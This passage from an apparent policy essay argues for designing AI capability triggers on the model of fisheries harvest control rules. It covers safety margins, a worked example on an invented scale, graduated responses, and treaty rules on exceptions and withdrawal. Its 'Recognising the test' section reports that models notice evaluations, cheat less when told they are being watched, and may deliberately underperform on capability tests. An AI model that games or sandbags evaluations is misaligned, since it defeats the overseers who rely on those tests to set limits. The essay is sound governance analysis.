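A biomass limit marks the point where a stock starts to lose its ability to replace itself. For AI, the equivalent is a level of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe thresholds that state directly how much risk is too much, such as a maximum increase in the chance of a given economic loss. They consider these more principled than capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues build on this by estimating expected harm as

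attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success,

and using the result to decide where a capability threshold should go. For cyberattacks, incident records give some evidence on all three terms, so new data can correct a bad estimate. For sophisticated biological attacks there is almost nothing to observe, and the paper declines to set a number.

The fisheries record is a reason not to let each party choose its own limit, as AI companies already do. Google DeepMind bases its cyber threshold on expected harm, while OpenAI bases its threshold on what a model can do, so the same model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, with a shared way of measuring it, that any company may tighten. This design is better because it prevents a government from claiming compliance by pointing to a limit nobody else uses.

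The number itself should go in an annex that the parties can revise. MSY stayed in the Law of the Sea Convention long after scientists had lost confidence in it as a target. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that any threshold written into rules be changeable.

### How much margin to leave

Because AI becomes more dangerous as capability rises, its trigger has to sit below the limit, not above it as in fisheries, where the danger is falling biomass.

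Take an invented scale on which the limit is 100. Tests have a typical error (σ) of 3 points, and a developer's best model improves by 14 points a year. Up to eight months can pass between one test and effective action: six until the next test, and two to put the response in place. With ICES's convention of a 5 percent risk, the calculation is

trigger = 100 − (1.645 × 3) − (14 × 8/12) = 100 − 4.9 − 9.3,

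or about 86. A developer whose best model is really at 90.7 will reach the limit in eight months. The chance that a test puts that model below the trigger, so that nobody acts until the next one, is 5 percent.

Slower testing lowers the trigger, because capability has longer to grow unseen.

| Months between tests | Months from test to effective action, at most | Allowance for growth | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
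| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 91.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.8 | 89.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 9.3 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 14 | 16.3 | 78.7 |

In this example, halving the eight-month delay raises the trigger by 4.7 points, while halving the measurement error raises it by 2.5. A developer that wants to work longer before reaching the trigger therefore has a reason to accept frequent tests.

If the tests are accurate, the margin means that action takes effect when the best model is between 88 and 95, so the developer gives up about four to ten months of progress that would have stayed within the limit.

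Developers already use the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers set a buffer in effective compute or in months because they cannot run tests constantly. Google's alert thresholds are rightly meant to cover the time until the next assessment, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no description of the buffer's size.

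Anthropic's biological trials show why the size of σ matters. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that the company had chosen beforehand as its signal. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals. If σ were only 0.1, a 5 percent risk would put the trigger at 1.84, and Opus 4.5 would have exceeded it.

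The margin of 14 points could be too small for two reasons. First, capability may jump when a developer finishes a new model, in which case the allowance should cover the largest plausible jump, not the average pace. Second, the tests may all err in the same direction. The formula has no term for this kind of error, called bias, which did the most damage with northern cod.

### What happens at the trigger

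A trigger needs to specify the action in as much detail as the threshold. Western Pacific tuna managers have a target for bigeye but no agreed response, so they would have to negotiate one if the stock declined. Anthropic's first policy had a similar gap. The company says it deliberately left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more.

A treaty could state that from the date of a reading above 86, the developer may not start a larger training run or use the model to improve its successors. It could also have an international secretariat issue the notice without a vote, as in the krill closure. Indian Ocean members, by contrast, can object to each new skipjack limit.

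If the rule went from full speed to a halt at 86, developers would have reason to dispute every reading near that number. Pew Charitable Trusts describe fisheries rules that tighten continuously as having, in effect, a continuous set of triggers. On the invented scale, the permitted growth in training compute could fall from its normal rate at 86 to half that rate at about 90 and zero at 95, which leaves room for measurement error below the limit. Better algorithms would still raise capability while compute was frozen, so the rule would also need progressively tighter restrictions on how developers use their models in research.

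FAO advised fisheries managers to agree on two actions, one to avoid a crisis and another in case a crisis occurs unexpectedly. The second is easy to forget when drafting rules for AI. A released model may turn out to be past 100 already, and a rule about future training would not help. The treaty should state who would then withdraw access, secure the model's files and warn other governments.

### Testing the rule and starting without enough data

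Before adopting a trigger, governments could test it in simulation, as fisheries scientists test a management procedure. The simulated developers would differ in how fast they progress, how honestly they report and how far tests understate what their models can do. Governments would score each candidate rule separately on how often a developer passes the limit before action takes effect and on how much harmless work the rule stops.

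The trigger of 86 can come too late if AI starts to automate research and the pace doubles to 28 points a year. With six months between tests and two to respond, action takes effect between two and eight months after a developer reaches the trigger, but at the doubled pace the developer passes the limit after 6.1 months. If the developer is equally likely to reach the trigger at any time between tests, it passes the limit before action takes effect in about 31 percent of cases, even with perfectly accurate tests. A trigger that allowed for both the faster pace and test error would be about 76.

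People who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress could still agree on a rule that worked under both sides' models, as southern bluefin tuna scientists did. But simulation results depend on which models are included, and AI has no established growth curve, so a simulation could rank triggers by safety but couldn't show that any of them is safe.

Waiting for full testing would also take too long. After promising harvest strategies, Western Pacific governments took eight years to produce the first one, which is 112 points on the invented scale. Governments should start with a provisional trigger and test it while it is in force, as Article 6 requires for fish when data are poor.

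The provisional value should be cautious in proportion to the uncertainty. If σ might be 6 instead of 3, the trigger falls to about 81. Da-Rocha and colleagues similarly find that, for fish, greater scientific uncertainty calls for a limit further from danger and a steeper response.

Missing data should tighten the rule automatically, because otherwise the easiest way for a developer to stay below a capability trigger is to skip tests. If a developer skips one, its last score could be raised by 1.2 points a month, the normal rate of growth, until it submits a new score. A developer last measured at 80 would reach the trigger after about five months. The whaling commission's catch limits work on the same principle.

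### Exceptions, objections and states that stay outside

Any rule needs a way to handle unforeseen events, but exceptions tend to grow. GovAI describes this happening in Anthropic's policy. The first version let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was likely to cause imminent catastrophe. By the second version, it was enough for a rival to have weaker safeguards, which is normal among competitors.

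The southern bluefin rules, which let scientists decide on exceptions, are a better model. In an AI treaty, an independent technical panel could tighten the response at once. Loosening it would require a vote of the parties, and any exemption would expire on a fixed date. The parties should also not exploit any tolerance built in for error, the way Atlantic tuna managers did when they turned a 20 percent allowance into a higher catch limit.

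Fisheries objection procedures are poorly suited to an AI trigger. When one state opts out of a catch cut, the others still save most of the fish, because total catch is the sum of what everyone takes. But the danger from a very capable model can depend on the single most advanced developer, so one objector may remove nearly all the protection. The only procedure worth copying is the South Pacific's, which limits objections to narrow grounds and has a panel review them quickly. The trigger should bind the objector during that review.

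States may refuse to join without some way out, and a right to withdraw after long notice is safer than a right to object. On the invented scale, a developer needs about a year to get from the trigger to the limit. A six-month notice period would let a government leave after the trigger was reached and get to the limit of 100 soon afterwards. A two-year period would give the other parties time to respond.

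Outsiders pose a different problem in AI than in fisheries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a common-pool resource as one that is costly to keep people from using and that each user depletes for the others. Fish fit that definition, but AI capability does not, because a developer that stops leaves no extra capability for its rivals to take. The developer does give up its lead, and with it customers, staff and perhaps military advantage. A fishing state that cooperates can expect a share of the recovered stock every year, but a developer that loses its lead may never regain it.

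The remedy is still to make staying outside the treaty less profitable. Members could restrict outsiders' access to advanced chips, computing services and customers, much as fishing states close ports and markets. That pressure has worked mainly on countries with little power to retaliate, and a government with its own leading AI developer could retaliate strongly. The treaty should therefore take effect only when every state that hosts such a developer has joined. The Arctic agreement brought in the distant fishing powers before any fleet arrived, but AI developers are already at work, so the divided krill negotiations are a better guide to how hard it would be to get all these states to join.

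### Where the comparison is weakest

*Recovery.* Fisheries managers who miss a limit usually get another chance, because a depleted stock can recover when fishing stops. A pause in AI development prevents further gains but does not undo a capability that developers have already reached, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied its files. Fish stocks do not always recover, however. Cleary, Cox and Schweigert (2010), in *Performance evaluation of harvest control rules for Pacific herring management*, found several herring stocks in British Columbia still too low to fish despite a rule in force since 1986.

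A 5 percent risk is therefore hard to defend for a limit that marks catastrophe. Reducing it to 1 percent raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.326 and lowers the trigger from about 86 to 84. The developer gives up less than two months of progress, which is a small loss if errors follow the normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than that distribution implies, the true risk will be above 1 percent, and only a wider margin or a second indicator would reduce it.

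*Recognising the test.* AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, unlike fish being counted by a survey vessel to set a quota. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

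When a model notices a test, the result does not always change. Anthropic's audits linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests the effect can be large. Adding one line to a task to tell the model that the environment measured its behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but its predecessor's only from 57 to 53. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

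That experiment measured conduct. A model that behaves better when watched may still show its full ability, but a capability trigger fails if the model deliberately underperforms. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in the biological trials, though chance could also explain the drop. If models hid 10 points of ability, a trigger of 86 would have to be lowered to 76, and repeating the test would not reveal the error. The problem is not confined to American models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

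The best protection is an indicator that the model cannot easily influence. Fleets hid their catches from Atlantic bluefin managers, who later chose a procedure that does not need a full catch history. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the pace of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the earlier trend. An acceleration across the whole field would be hard for a model to disguise, but it has to happen before anyone can measure it, so this indicator responds late.

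Scientists can compare limits across many fish stocks, including some that collapsed and some that recovered. Nobody has watched a series of AI systems pass a dangerous level and recorded where the harm began. Such a record is gradually accumulating for cybersecurity, but Anterola and colleagues point out that a risk model for biological attacks cannot be checked against events that have never happened. An AI limit is therefore much more of a political judgement than a biomass limit, and governments should present it as one. If they claimed more precision than they had, the first error would discredit the rule.

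### What may be easier

AI has far fewer actors to watch than most shared fisheries. Anterola and colleagues cite a comparison by the research group METR that covered twelve companies' safety policies. Nine set capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development, which means many of the likely participants have already accepted, on paper, the principle of setting triggers in advance. The largest training runs also need data centres that use enormous amounts of power, and these are harder to hide than a longliner that can change its name and flag.

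Inspectors could meter computing at those sites much as vessels report krill catches every few days. This advantage may not last, because as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power, and smaller sites will matter more. Inspectors would also need more than metering to distinguish dangerous research from harmless work.

Evaluators can copy a model and test it as often as their resources allow, whereas fisheries scientists may get only one survey a year. Four independent repeats halve the random error, which would raise the trigger from about 86 to 88 on the invented scale. Repeating the test does not reduce bias, including any that arises because the model detects every test.

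### The case against fixed triggers

The sharpest criticism of reference points comes from within fisheries science, where Hilborn (2002), in *The Dark Side of Reference Points*, argues that managers cannot reliably estimate the quantities their formulas need. Stock estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, and two successive assessments of sablefish off the American west coast differed tenfold, mainly because the assessors changed their assumptions. Thresholds borrowed from another country can be just as misleading. New Zealand's snapper and rock lobster stocks had stayed at around 10 percent of their unfished level or less for thirty years while producing close to their maximum yield, yet a standard American rule would have closed both fisheries immediately.

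Hilborn also thinks debate over thresholds distracts scientists from collecting data, reducing oversized fleets and building institutions that work. AI researchers could likewise spend years refining a threshold while no government has the power to inspect a data centre.

Hilborn still accepts commitments made in advance, but he prefers simple rules tied to something managers measure directly, such as the New Zealand lobster rule that in 1999 lowered catches in two areas and raised them in one. He says a precautionary system needs measurements, rules for responding to them and the ability to enforce the response. That supports basing an AI trigger on published test scores and metered computing rather than on a company's private estimate of overall risk.

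A wrong threshold is a greater danger in AI than in fisheries because there is little evidence for choosing one. A trigger set too high gives false comfort, while one set too low stops useful work and may lead governments to abandon the whole system after a few false alarms. A graduated response limits the damage from a low trigger, and scheduled reviews can correct either mistake. But neither protects against a trigger so high that nobody discovers the error until after the harm. That is the best reason to start low and raise the trigger as evidence accumulates.

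A second objection is that developers could game the trigger. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have brought burdensome safeguards or even a pause. The same incentive led fishing states to dispute stock estimates. Outside testers, unpublished test questions and the automatic rise for missing scores would make gaming harder. A mild first step would also help, since a developer has less reason to hide a reading of 87 if it only slows the next training run.

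The last objection is that requirements set in advance are too rigid. According to GovAI, Anthropic now regards specifying safeguards for much more advanced models as "overly rigid". Nobody in 2023 could have written good technical requirements for the models of 2026. But a treaty can avoid much of this problem by fixing who must stop, when, and what they must demonstrate before they resume, while letting a panel set and update the technical standard.

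Flexibility also leaves decisions open to pressure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that experts should settle thresholds when they design a test, because disputes at that stage do far less harm than disputes over a result. Canada's ministers had complete flexibility over northern cod and used it to set catches well above the advised level. An AI developer with a finished model and a rival close behind would face similar pressure and have far less time to decide.
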